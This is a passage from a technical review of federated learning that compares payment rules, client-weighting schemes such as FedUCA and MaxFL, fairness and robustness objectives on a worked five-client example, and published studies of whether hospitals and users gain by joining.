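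In the test, one client holds back while three do not, and the theory assumes that extra data never make anyone's model worse. Free-riding is therefore a different problem from harmful averaging. A federation can have both if some clients contribute too little even though they would gain from participating, and others stay away because they would lose from it.

### Paying clients to contribute

Payments between clients can make it worthwhile to contribute more. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, compare two payment rules that each sum to zero, so the server neither makes nor loses money. They let agent i choose how many records sᵢ to contribute, at a cost of γᵢ per record. The value of the model to the agent is

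1 − ξᵢ^(−β), where ξᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

The weight wᵢⱼ measures how useful agent j's records are to agent i, with wᵢᵢ = 1. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data lose value.

The Shapley rule pays each agent the difference between its Shapley value and the value it gets from the model. The Shapley value is the agent's average contribution to everyone's total over all the orders in which the agents could have joined. Each agent's total benefit therefore equals its contribution by this measure, a property Alkarmi and colleagues call reciprocity. The Externality rule refunds an agent's costs and charges it β·ξᵢ^(−β−1)·(ξᵢ − 1), which is the data available to it times the value it would get from one more unit.

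The Shapley rule makes agents contribute too much. It credits them partly for what their data would have added to small groups, where each record is worth more than in the full federation. Suppose three identical agents find each other's data fully useful, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1.

| Arrangement | Records per agent | Value of the model | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.92 | 0.415 | 0.223 |
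| Shapley | 3.13 | 0.690 | 0.377 |
| Externality | 1.69 | 0.595 | 0.425 |

Both rules are individually rational in this case, and Alkarmi and colleagues prove that they are whenever the agents are alike. The Externality rule gives the higher net benefit because it leads to the contributions that maximise the agents' total welfare.

A short proof shows that, when agents differ, only the Externality rule keeps every agent at least as well off as it would be alone, provided that no agent's data harm another.

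1. The refund cancels the agent's costs, so its net benefit is 1 − ξ^(−β) − β·ξ^(−β−1)·(ξ − 1). This rises with ξ, the data available to it.
2. An agent working alone stops when one more record is worth exactly its cost, so γ = β·ξ^(−β−1). Its total cost then equals the charge in step 1, and the same formula gives its net benefit, at a different ξ.
3. At the social optimum, γ equals the value of one more record to the agent plus its value to everyone else.
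4. If the value to everyone else is zero or more, the value to the agent itself is at most γ. Its ξ is then at least as high as it would be alone, and so is its net benefit.

The Shapley rule can leave a participant worse off than it would be alone, even if all the weights are positive. Suppose a hospital's records are almost useless to the others, while theirs are useful to it. Its Shapley value reflects little more than what its own records add to its own model. Those records add less once it has the others' data, yet the payment charges it for the full value of that data, so it loses by joining. Under the Externality rule it would be no worse off than alone.

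Guaranteeing individual rationality means giving up some reciprocity. In one of Alkarmi and colleagues' examples with three dissimilar agents, the Externality rule gave one agent 1.39 times its Shapley value and another 0.80 times its own.

### When data harm others

In a federation where averaging hurts, some of the weights wᵢⱼ are negative, and step 4 of the proof works in both directions. If an agent's records harm the others on balance, the value to it of one more record must exceed γ, so it has less useful data than it would have alone and is worse off. Suppose an agent contributes something and the others' data do it no net harm. Under the Externality rule, it then does at least as well as alone exactly when its own data do no net harm to the others. Alkarmi and colleagues consider this the right result because it gives harmful agents a reason to leave.

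The Shapley rule also depends on how the others' data affect the agent. In a four-agent example, the rule kept a mildly harmful agent if the others' data harmed that agent too, because it compensated the agent for the damage. If the agent benefited from the others' data, the rule kept it only if it clearly benefited them in return.

These results depend on a simple model in which each agent's data have a fixed usefulness to every other agent. In *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive an error formula for linear models that shows why usefulness may not be fixed. In the mean-estimation example, if every client's model counts equally in the average, two clients with 5 records each have an error of 1.50. Adding a third client with 2 records raises the error to 1.67, and adding a fourth with 5 records lowers it to 1.44,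 so whether a client benefits from joining depends on who else joins. Their mechanism also lets clients buy the finished model, and the server passes the buyers' payments on to the clients that trained it.

Neither payment rule has much support from real training. Alkarmi and colleagues' only test with a trained model used three agents, each with 400 handwritten digits spread evenly over the ten classes. The agents therefore did not differ in the way that makes averaging fail. Alkarmi and colleagues also assumed that agents stayed regardless of their loss, and they found the Externality outcome by solving directly for the best total. A practical procedure for the agents to reach it remains future work.

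### FedUCA: adjusting weights to keep clients

Hospitals may be unable or unwilling to pay each other. FedUCA, which Yashwanth and colleagues proposed in May 2026, uses only each client's weight in the average to give it a reason to stay.

1. The server sends each client the global model and tells it what weight its last update received.
2. The client subtracts its own share, which leaves a model of the rest of the federation, and trains locally.
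3. It measures the held-out accuracy of mixtures that give its own model a weight r and the rest 1 − r, for various r. It fits a curve −ar² + br + c to the results, with a positive.
4. It sends the server a, b and c, and a threshold, the lowest utility it will accept. It sends its model update only if it accepts the global model.
5. The server looks for weights that put every client's utility above its threshold. If it can't satisfy them all, it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls.
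6. It averages the updates with those weights, reusing the last update from any client that refused.

In step 5 the server chooses five sets of weights and draws random proportions in which to combine them. The clients' utility curves bend downwards, so a client's utility at the average weight is at least as high as the average of its utilities at the five weights. For example, suppose a client's utility at weight r is 0.70 − (r − 0.4)². Weights of 0.2 and 0.6 each give it 0.66, but their average, 0.4, gives it 0.70. If the server requires the average of the utilities to reach the client's threshold, the client's utility at the average weight is at least 0.04 above that threshold.

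This surplus can't satisfy clients when no single set of weights can, although Yashwanth and colleagues say it can, because the average weights are themselves a single set and meet any threshold that the mixture meets. A direct search could have found them. The benefit in practice probably comes from cases where the server can't satisfy everyone. Minimising squared shortfalls tends to leave many clients slightly below their thresholds, and a small surplus lifts some of them above. On CIFAR-10, using five sets of weights instead of one raised participation from 29 to 53 per cent and accuracy from 63.8 to 66.9 per cent.

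If no client would accept, the server picks one at random and gives it enough weight to satisfy it, so at least one client takes part in the next round. This keeps training going but doesn't protect the other clients.

### How much FedUCA gains

Plain federated averaging collapsed in these experiments when clients could refuse from the start, so the version with five compulsory rounds is a fairer comparison. The table covers 10 clients, or 20 for CIFAR-100, over 100 rounds.

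| Data set and α | Accuracy, federated averaging after compulsory rounds | Accuracy, FedUCA | Participation, FedUCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 47.7% | 66.9% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 51.6% | 71.9% | 51% |
| FMNIST, 0.5 | 77.6% | 83.2% | 53% |
| FMNIST, 1.0 | 75.8% | 83.5% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 33.5% | 42.5% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, 1.0 | 48.9% | 50.2% | 53% |

FedUCA was more accurate in all six settings, but nearly half of the clients still refused in a typical round. Yashwanth and colleagues object that compulsory rounds would require payment or legal authority, neither of which FedUCA needs.

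Part of FedUCA's lead comes from an easier acceptance test. Clients under the other methods compared the actual global model with their own, while FedUCA's clients relied on their fitted curves, which are slightly optimistic because they include the client's newest training. When Yashwanth and colleagues applied the same check the other clients used to FedUCA on CIFAR-10, its participation fell to 40 per cent and its accuracy to 58 per cent, still well above federated averaging. They also ran all methods with one common threshold between the local and global models' accuracies. At α = 1.0, FedUCA reached 67.0 per cent accuracy, against 47.7 for federated averaging with compulsory rounds. At α = 0.5 they were about equal, at 48.1 and 47.1 per cent.

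The same refusal rule makes it awkward to combine personal models with a shared one. On CIFAR-10, only 8 per cent of clients accepted the shared model under Ditto, because each client compared it with a better personal model. That may be a good outcome for Ditto's clients, but the shared model gets worse.

### Misreported thresholds

FedUCA assumes that clients report their curves and thresholds truthfully. Yashwanth and colleagues argue that institutions that deal with each other repeatedly have reason to be honest, but they do not claim that honesty is always a client's best strategy.

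Clients have an incentive to exaggerate their thresholds. With the curve 0.70 − (r − 0.4)², a client with a true threshold of 0.61 would accept any weight between 0.1 and 0.7. If it reports 0.69, the server must give it a weight between 0.3 and 0.5. A client that would otherwise have received 0.1 gains influence, and if the server can't meet the inflated demand, the client can still accept whatever it gets.

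Yashwanth and colleagues tested what happens when every client inflates its threshold. On CIFAR-10, an inflation of 5 per cent reduced participation from 53 to 40 per cent and accuracy from 66.9 to 63.9 per cent. At 10 per cent, participation fell to 1.3 per cent and accuracy to 10.8 per cent, about what random guessing would give. They reason that if exaggeration benefited one client, all would do it and all would lose. But that describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each client may still gain by exaggerating, whatever the others do. The clients in the test also left when the server failed to meet their inflated thresholds, whereas a client that was bluffing would stay.

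MaxFL creates an incentive for a different lie. A client's weight is highest, at 0.25, when its loss equals its threshold, so a client gains the most weight by reporting a threshold equal to its current loss. In Cho and colleagues' method, each client calculates its own weight and sends it to the server, which receives neither the loss nor the threshold, so a client can claim 0.25 in every round.

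A client gains the most influence by lying about its threshold when the model satisfies nobody. Suppose five clients train in a round and each has a loss 5 above its true threshold. If all report honestly, each gets a weight of 0.0066 and a fifth of the influence. If one claims that its threshold equals its loss while the others report honestly, it gets 90 per cent of the influence.

Misreporting can also reverse MaxFL's main advantage, which is that it ignores outliers. In the earlier mean-estimation example, two clients have estimates of 0 and a third has an estimate of 3. With honest reports, MaxFL settles at about 0.001, while the plain average is 1. If the third client always reports its current loss as its threshold, its pull on the model is proportional to 0.25 · (3 − w), which fades only as the model nears 3. The honest clients' pull fades at a distance, and it stays smaller than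 the third client's until the model reaches 2.997, almost exactly the third client's estimate. With three honest clients at 0, training that starts at 0 stops at 0.81, slightly beyond the plain average of 0.75.

Fixing the thresholds before training would not remove the incentive. On a ten-class problem, assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of about 2.3. A client that reports a threshold of 1.15 keeps a weight of at least 0.18, nearly three quarters of the maximum, as long as its loss stays between 0 and 2.3.

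Neither Cho and colleagues nor Yashwanth and colleagues tested this manipulation, so its effect on a neural network is still unknown. The corrupted clients in the MaxFL experiments overstated their losses instead, and the FedUCA experiments tested inflated thresholds only on FedUCA.

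## Whom each objective gives up: five clients compared

The objectives differ first in which clients' losses they allow to rise so that others' can fall. Suppose five clients share a model with a single weight w, and the values of w that suit them best are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 5 and 8.8. A client with best value θ has loss (w − θ)² and is satisfied if w lies within 1 of θ, so its loss threshold is 1. For now, the server knows all five values exactly, so any difference in the results comes from the objective alone.

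| Objective | w | Loss of client at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.8 | At 5 | At 8.8 | Mean loss | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.00 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 33.6 | 11.6 | 0 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 3.83 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 0 |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 4.26 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 20.6 | 13.2 | 1 |
| Worst-case | 4.40 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 0.4 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 1 |
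| Median | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 17.6 | 64.0 | 16.5 | 3 |
| MaxFL, best solution | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 21.2 | 70.6 | 18.4 | 3 |
| MaxFL, started from the average | 5.00 | 25.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 0 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 1 |

The median minimises the sum of the clients' distances from w, while the average minimises the sum of the squares of those distances. EAGLE penalises differences between the clients' loss gaps. Here each client's gap equals its loss, because every client could reach zero loss alone.

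Moving the model from 3.0 to 3.1 shows how the objectives weigh some clients' losses against others'. The losses of the clients at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 rise by 0.61, 0.53 and 0.45, and those of the clients at 5 and 8.8 fall by 0.39 and 1.15. The total rises by 0.05, so the move is slightly bad under the average objective. It is good under q-FFL, which weights each change by the client's loss, because the client at 8.8 has by far the largest loss. It is also good under the worst-case objective, and would be even if the three increases were ten times as large. The satisfied share stays the same because no client crosses its threshold.

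The worst-case objective depends only on the two extreme clients. If the last client's best value were 10.8 instead of 8.8, the worst-case model would move by 1.0 and the average by 0.4, while the median and MaxFL's best solution would stay where they are. Despite its influence, the last client has a loss of 19.4 under the worst-case model, far above its threshold. This objective satisfies only the client at 5, which happens to be near the midpoint of the two extremes.

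Counting satisfied clients does not measure how poorly a model serves the others. MaxFL's best solution serves the three similar clients almost perfectly, but its mean loss is 58 per cent above the minimum, and nearly all of the loss falls on the two distant clients. The count is also sensitive to the threshold. q-FFL misses the tolerance for the client at 5 by 0.17, so a tolerance of 1.2 would raise its count from zero to one without changing the model.

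### Where MaxFL ends depends on where it starts

MaxFL satisfies three clients only if training reaches its best solution. A server might reasonably start from an existing federated average, which is 3.0 here. The gradient at that point is one fifth of the sum of the last column below.

| Client | Loss minus threshold | Weight q | Slope of its loss | Weight × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 0.0003 | 6.0 | 0.002 |
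| 0.4 | 5.76 | 0.0031 | 5.2 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 3.84 | 0.0206 | 4.4 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.0452 | −4.0 | −0.181 |
| 8.8 | 32.64 | almost 0 | −11.6 | almost 0 |

The sum is about −0.07, and gradient descent moves against the gradient, so w increases. The client at 5 then gains weight, the other three lose it, and with small steps training stops almost exactly at 5. The client at 5 outweighs the other three because it is slightly closer to the starting point, at a distance of 2.0 compared with 2.2 for the nearest of the three.

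Training that starts anywhere between 0.4 and the tipping point of about 2.93 ends at 0.4. The client at 8.8 has no measurable influence on the gradient, but it determines the outcome because it helps set the average from which training starts. If its best value were 8.4, the average would be 2.92 and MaxFL would serve the three similar clients instead.

These results are consistent with the published theory, because Cho and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point, and w = 5 is one. Their three-client illustration, in which the model settles on the two similar clients, shows where the objective is lowest, but not whether training from a given start would get there. Their printed pseudocode leaves out the factor 1 − σ and leads to a different result. At w = 3 it gives every client a weight above 0.95, so the model barely moves from the average. It settles at 2.99 and satisfies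 no client.

A server could train from several starting points, such as each client's local model, and keep the result that satisfies the most clients. That works here because any starting point among the three similar clients leads to 0.4. For a neural network, each extra starting point requires another training run.

### Adding noise

Now suppose each client has to estimate its best value, with an error of variance 1. The expected loss of a local model is then 1, the same as the threshold above.

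| Arrangement | Client at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.8 | At 5 | At 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five average | 9.20 | 6.96 | 5.04 | 4.20 | 33.84 |
| First three average, others alone | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First three average, all five use the result | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 21.49 | 70.89 |

Averaging all five clients hurts every one of them. If only the first three average, each of those three does better than it would alone, and the other two do no worse. This grouping is also stable, because any two of the three would have an error of at least 0.54 as a pair, and including either distant client would only add bias.

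The last two rows differ only in whether the distant clients must use the shared model, and the three similar clients do equally well in both. So if a client can refuse the shared model and has a usable one of its own, MaxFL's best solution and grouping give the same result, and a client that is given up loses only the chance to gain. A client that must use the shared model ends up far worse off.

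Grouping does not help the two distant clients. As with the unusual hospital earlier, even the best mixture with the similar clients' average would lower the error of the client at 5 by only about 4 per cent.

The server also has to work out which clients are alike, and with this much noise it will often be wrong. A test at the conventional five per cent level would fail to distinguish the clients at 0.8 and 5 in about 16 per cent of draws, and the clients at 5 and 8.8 in about 23 per cent. It would also wrongly separate the clients at 0 and 0.8 in about 9 per cent. If the client at 5 always joined the first three, the four clients' errors would be 2.65, 1.57, 0.81 and 12.15, so only the client at 0.8 would still gain.

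### Serving a majority at a minority's expense

The main argument for serving the majority is that trying to protect the worst-served clients can drive the majority away without helping anyone. Cho and colleagues say that fairness methods may help the worst-served clients but can make the model unappealing to the best-served, who then have no reason to take part. In the example, moving the model from 0.4 to 4.4 takes a good model away from three clients and leaves the client at 8.8 with one it still wouldn't use.

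Their experiments support the same conclusion, though less strongly than their text suggests. The text says fairness methods satisfy under 1 per cent of clients, but the table gives 3 per cent on FMNIST and 9 per cent on Sent140 for q-FFL with q = 1, against 55 and 41 per cent for MaxFL. Clients lost little accuracy under q-FFL when each could use whichever of the global and local models met its requirement. Their average accuracy was then 99.24 per cent on FMNIST, compared with 99.29 under MaxFL, and 53.10 on Sent140, compared with 53.93.

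Someone who favors protecting the worst-off clients can reply that those clients all had a local model to fall back on, while a phone with a handful of messages may not. Reducing the loss from 70.6 to 19.4 could help such a client a lot, even though both figures miss its threshold, and the satisfied share does not reflect that improvement.

Another objection is that the comparison counts clients rather than the people the model affects. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers on fairness and bias, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) point out that a phone's owner both supplies the data and is affected by the model, whereas a hospital or bank is a client whose decisions affect other people. A hospital can leave a federation that serves it badly, but its patients cannot make that choice. If the hospital at 8.8 treats more people than the other four together, satisfying three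 of the five clients means failing most of the patients.

Taik and colleagues especially criticise schemes that reward clients by their measured contribution and give weaker models to those who contribute little. Such measures tend to favour data that resemble the majority's, so a client with rare data gets a worse model and has less reason to stay. If it leaves, the next model is skewed even further towards the majority. They see this as protecting the system at the expense of its users. Cho and colleagues also worry about clients leaving, but mainly because departures shrink the pool of training data. By that reasoning, the server has no particular reason to keep the client at 8.8, whose data would make the model worse for the other four.

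No single value of w is good for both 0 and 8.8, so some client has to be served badly, and the three similar clients didn't cause that. I think this is a fair defense of favoring the majority when there can be only one model. Where separate models are possible, as in the noisy example, the majority gains nothing from imposing its model on the minority. The defense is strongest when the server can maintain only one model and clients can freely refuse it, and weakest when people must use whatever model the server sends.

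*E2FL* (2022) distinguishes equality, meaning similar performance for every client, from equity, meaning similar performance for majority and minority groups. Its method gives each group an equal vote on the global model, which changes the result in the example. With one vote per client, 0.8 beats any other value in a head-to-head vote because at least three of the five clients prefer it. With one vote per group, where the groups are the three similar clients, the client at 5 and the client at 8.8, the winner is 5. That satisfies the client at 5 but gives the three similar clients losses of 17.6 to 25. Equal group votes protect a minority from being outnumbered, but they also let two single clients outvote three who agree. *E2FL* also notes that clients may not know which group they belong to.

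*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) takes a middle position. It gives each client a utility that falls as its loss rises. A subset S of the n clients can object if some other model would give every member at least its present utility, and at least one member more, even after the new utilities are multiplied by |S|/n. A model is core stable if no subset can object. A small group therefore needs a large gain to object. For example, a single client out of five must be able to more than quintuple its utility. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that core stability guarantees each client at least 1/n of its best possible utility.

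To test core stability on the five clients, let a client's utility be 77.44 minus its loss, where 77.44 is the largest loss any of them could have with a model between 0 and 8.8. At w = 0.4 the client at 8.8 has a utility of 6.9, less than a fifth of 77.44, so MaxFL's best solution isn't core stable. The median fails for the same reason. Moving the model to w = 0.95 is enough to pass, and it still satisfies the same three clients. The plain average also passes, although it satisfies none of the clients.

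The result depends on the zero point chosen for utility. The survey describes the core as scale-invariant, so multiplying one client's utility by a constant doesn't change the result, but adding a constant can. With 100 in place of 77.44, the model at 0.4 also passes. Core stability rules out the most extreme neglect of a minority, but how extreme depends on the chosen zero point, and the guarantee of 1/n is very weak in a large federation.

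### If the distant clients are faulty

The comparison so far assumes that the clients at 5 and 8.8 have unusual but accurate data. If their labels are wrong or their sensors are broken, only the other three clients' losses matter, and the ranking changes. The last column shows the model if the faulty client at 8.8 reported 88, for instance because of a misplaced decimal point.

| Objective | Mean loss of the three sound clients | w if the last client reports 88 |
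|---|---|---|
| MaxFL, best solution | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Average | 6.87 | 18.84 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 11.87 | 34.89 |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 15.00 | 44.64 |
| Worst-case | 16.11 | 44.00 |
| MaxFL, started from the average | 21.27 | 18.84 |

The objectives that protect the worst-off now do more harm than the plain average, because they give the most influence to the clients whose data is most wrong. The median and MaxFL's best solution, which abandoned two honest clients before, are now the right answers. MaxFL does worst when it starts from the average, since it gives a perfect model to a faulty client and abandons all the sound ones. With the misplaced decimal point, it stays at its starting value of 18.84, because every client's loss there is so far above its threshold that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the client's weight to zero.

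In Cho and colleagues' sabotage test, the corrupted clients reported very large losses, and MaxFL gives such losses little weight. But the client at 5 is wrong by only a moderate amount, so it is close enough to the starting point to pull the model toward it.

The server can't easily tell clients with rare data from clients with mislabelled data. *FedPCA* (2025) finds that both have higher losses than ordinary clients. Fair methods give a high-loss client more weight, while robust methods filter it out. Combining the two approaches made the model more robust but reduced the attention given to rare-data clients. Taik and colleagues warn that a client mistaken for an attacker may lose its reputation, its rewards and its place in later projects.

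*FedTilt* (2025) shows the same conflict within a single formula. Its tilt setting raises the influence of high losses when positive and lowers it when negative. In a toy problem with two clients, the researchers created outliers by adding random noise to a tenth of one class's examples. A tilt of −100 kept the outliers from affecting the boundary between the classes, while a positive tilt magnified their influence. These outliers were individual examples, but the idea extends to clients. A tilt that weights each of the five clients by e to the power of minus its loss would also ignore the two distant ones at its best solution. Starting from 3.0, the model would move towards 5, as it does with MaxFL.

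The robust methods also have a practical limit. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that a server must see the individual updates to compute a median, and secure aggregation hides them. The guide suggests that separate models might ease the tension between fairness and robustness. In the example they do, because the server can leave the clients at 5 and 8.8 with their own models without deciding whether they are faulty or just different. The three sound clients keep their errors of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.49 either way.

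A faulty client closer to the others would be harder to exclude but would do less damage. If it were at 2, the test above would distinguish it from the client at 0.4 only about one time in five. With that client in the group, the three sound clients would have expected errors of 0.89, 0.41 and 0.25, all below the 1.00 each would have alone.

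## How often real participants lose by joining

The five-client example, which places two clients far from the rest, shows who loses when participants differ greatly, but not how much real participants differ. Most published evidence on that comes from benchmarks whose designers create the differences. Fewer studies use data from separate people or hospitals, and only some of those compare every participant's federated model with the one it could have trained alone.

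### How benchmarks make clients differ

Researchers usually simulate clients by dividing one standard data set among them. One method gives each client only a few classes, as McMahan and colleagues did with handwritten digits. The other, which *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) applied to photographs, draws each client's class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution. When the parameter α is large, every client's mix is close to the overall mix, but as α shrinks, most clients end up with little more than one or two classes.

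The same α can describe very different federations. The 2019 paper multiplies α by each class's overall share, so with ten equally common classes each class gets a tenth of α. Other papers give each class the full α. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) does this with α set to 0.5 to imitate real-world conditions. The table shows the chance that two random images from one client belong to the same class, which would be 10 per cent with an even mix of ten classes.

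| α | Full α for each class | α divided among ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 70% |
| 1 | 18% | 55% |
| 10 | 11% | 18% |

On average, a client's most common class makes up at least this share of its images, so a local model that always predicts that class is right at least this often without having learned anything about images.

A client with only one class has a perfect local model, and with two classes the local model is still very hard to beat. Suppose a shared model mistakes an image for each of the nine wrong classes 2 per cent of the time, which makes it 82 per cent accurate. Eight of those classes never occur at the client, so 16 of the 18 percentage points of error come from mistakes that a model trained only on the client's two classes can't make.

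*A Comparative Evaluation of FedAvg and Per-FedAvg Algorithms* (Reguieg, El Hanjri and colleagues, 2023) reports that PerFedAvg, which prepares a shared model for local training, reached 75 to 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 but just under 60 per cent at α = 0.5. Accuracy was probably higher at α = 0.1, where clients were less similar, because each client had fewer classes to tell apart.

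Splitting by label leaves out most other differences. In *FLamby*, a collection of medical data sets for federated learning, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues (2022) give the example of tissue slides. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain, store and scan the slides, which an artificial split can't easily reproduce. A benchmark built this way may therefore exaggerate differences in labels and omit differences in inputs.

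Benchmark designers could at least match their label mixes to those of real federations. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) sums the absolute differences between a client's class shares and the population's, which gives 0 for identical mixes and at most 2. A client with equal numbers from two of ten equally common classes scores 1.6. Anyone who knows a real federation's label counts can compute the same figure.

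### Reddit users in 2020

*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) made an early comparison of federated and solo training for individual participants. It treated 80,000 Reddit users, each with 150 to 500 posts from one month, as clients and trained a federated network to predict the next word. Each user also trained a model alone, and the paper tested both models on the most recent tenth of that user's posts. A second experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated clients with α = 0.9.

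Yu and colleagues combined the updates in three ways: plain averaging, a private version and a robust version. The private version limits the size of each update and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about any one user. The robust version takes the median of each weight instead of the mean. The table shows the share of clients whose own model was more accurate than the shared one.

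| Method | Reddit users | CIFAR-10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 9.2% | 1% |
| Private version | 21.2% | 11% |
| Median | 52.2% | 34% |

Plain averaging left 7,377 Reddit users worse off than training alone, a small but not negligible minority. The median, which protected the similar clients from outliers in the five-client example, left more than half the users worse off. The artificial split was the milder test here, so constructed benchmarks don't always overstate the problem. Whether they do depends on α and on how well a client can do alone with about 500 images.

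Further training on each user's own posts raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.3 points on average. Yu and colleagues say in their summary that this makes the federated model better than the local one even for users who had no reason to join. But they also report that the adapted median model beat the local model for only 80 per cent of users, so a fifth would still have done better alone.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The network was small and started from random weights, whereas starting from pretrained weights makes clients' updates more alike. All users' local models were also trained with the same settings, and careful tuning might have made more of them competitive.

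### Studies that report only averages

Phones should gain from joining more often than institutions, because each phone has so little data. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) notes that a keyboard user typically has hundreds of examples, while the standard measure of the model's complexity is in the millions. With so few examples, the usual guarantee for a local model is too weak to be informative.

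Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) found large average gains on phone-like data in *Motley*, a benchmark built from naturally divided data. They tested on clients that had not taken part in training, each of which used half its data to train a local model. They report the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across clients, but not how many clients lost.

Those two figures do limit how many clients can have gained nothing. If clients' gains average m with standard deviation s, the fraction that gained nothing is at most s²/(s² + m²), by Cantelli's inequality. The value of s can't exceed the sum of the two models' standard deviations, and the last column uses that upper limit.

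| Data | Clients | Local model | Federated averaging | Largest possible share not gaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow posts | 380,000 | 6.2% | 26.9% | 8% |
| TED talks | 4,184 | 5.6% | 16.0% | 25% |
| Landmark photographs | 1,262 | 17.3% | 56.4% | 40% |
| Handwritten characters | 3,400 | 59.4% | 84.4% | 54% |

The true shares are probably much lower, but on handwriting, an average gain of 25 points is still consistent with half the clients gaining nothing.

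Institutions have more data, and their results are mixed. In *A Comprehensive View of Personalized Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Clinical Datasets*, Tavakoli, Emerson and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on three of the FLamby data sets and on two tasks with records from Canadian hospitals. The table combines their averages with those from Motley. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't, and Dice measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one. Higher is better for every measure except squared error.

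| Task | Clients | Measure | Own model | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | Accuracy | 93.7% | 88.6% |
| School results | 139 | Squared error | 0.0121 | 0.0130 |
| Alzheimer's scans | 9 | Squared error | 0.0177 | 0.0141 |
| Heart disease | 4 | Accuracy | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| Brain outlines | 3 | Dice | 0.974 | 0.985 |
| Skin lesions | 6 | Balanced accuracy | 63.4% | 65.7% |
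| Deaths in hospital | 7 | AUC | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| Delirium | 6 | AUC | 0.804 | 0.830 |

The average participant lost on three of the eight tasks. The vehicle sensors lost most, with an error rate 1.8 times as high under the shared model. Fine-tuning the shared model removed the average loss on the vehicle and school tasks. On heart disease, all five methods that gave each hospital its own model reached at least 80 per cent.

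Changing the training method can reverse these comparisons. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues found no benefit from collaboration on the brain outlines, but Tavakoli and colleagues found a clear benefit after switching to a more modern optimiser. Some reported failures of federated learning are therefore due to how the models were trained.

Whether hospitals lose by joining also depends on the baseline. FLamby tests each hospital's "local" model on every hospital's patients. On heart disease, the four local models averaged between 58.9 and 73.5 per cent by that measure, so the shared model, at 72.4 per cent, beats three of them. But a hospital deciding whether to join cares about its own patients. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore added a baseline that tests each local model on its own hospital's patients, and the shared model does worse than that baseline.

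Even that loss is uncertain. In FLamby's standard split, the smallest of the four hospitals has 16 test patients, so each counts for 1.6 points of the four-hospital average. Two more correct predictions there would erase the 2.4-point gap. The published confidence interval has zero width because it reflects only differences between training runs, not the small number of patients.

Some averages can't show how often participants lose by joining. *Federated Learning of Medical Concepts Embedding using BEHRT* (2023) reports that federated training beat local training by 4 to 10 points of average precision, but it weights the local results by each client's number of patients, so a few large clients could produce most of that gain. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, about a network of German hospitals, gives one overall score for the federated model, 0.754, against 0.719 for a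 model trained on the pooled data. Neither score shows whether joining would serve a given hospital's own patients better.

### Studies that report every hospital

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used the records of 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Each hospital set aside a fifth of its patients and compared the federated and local models on them. For logistic regression, federated averaging raised AUC by 0.0018 on average, but only nine of the 21 hospitals gained.

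The average gain was much larger for a small neural network, at 0.060. More than a quarter of that average came from the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients and gained 0.351. Another hospital lost 0.088 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.153), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The two largest hospitals did slightly better with their own models under both methods. A third method, which combines decision trees grown at each hospital instead of averaging weights, helped 16 of the 21 hospitals.

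This is roughly what mean estimation predicts, but most hospitals' confidence intervals included zero, so the number of hospitals that gained is uncertain. Wichmann and colleagues also did little tuning of either kind of model.

In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) found fewer losers among 23 American hospitals that predicted kidney injury after heart surgery. Each hospital trained a model once, and the federation learned how to combine the models' predictions. On later patients, the local model beat the federated one at one, five and four hospitals for the three levels of injury severity. Those hospitals were mostly the largest, and the differences were small. Five of the 23 had too few cases to train a local model even for the broadest outcome, so they had no real alternative to joining.

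*Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The study used five intensive-care databases with 24,521 patients, and the local model beat the federated one at all five.

| Database | Local AUC | Federated AUC | Pooled-data AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (United States) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
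| MIMIC-IV (United States) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Augsburg | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
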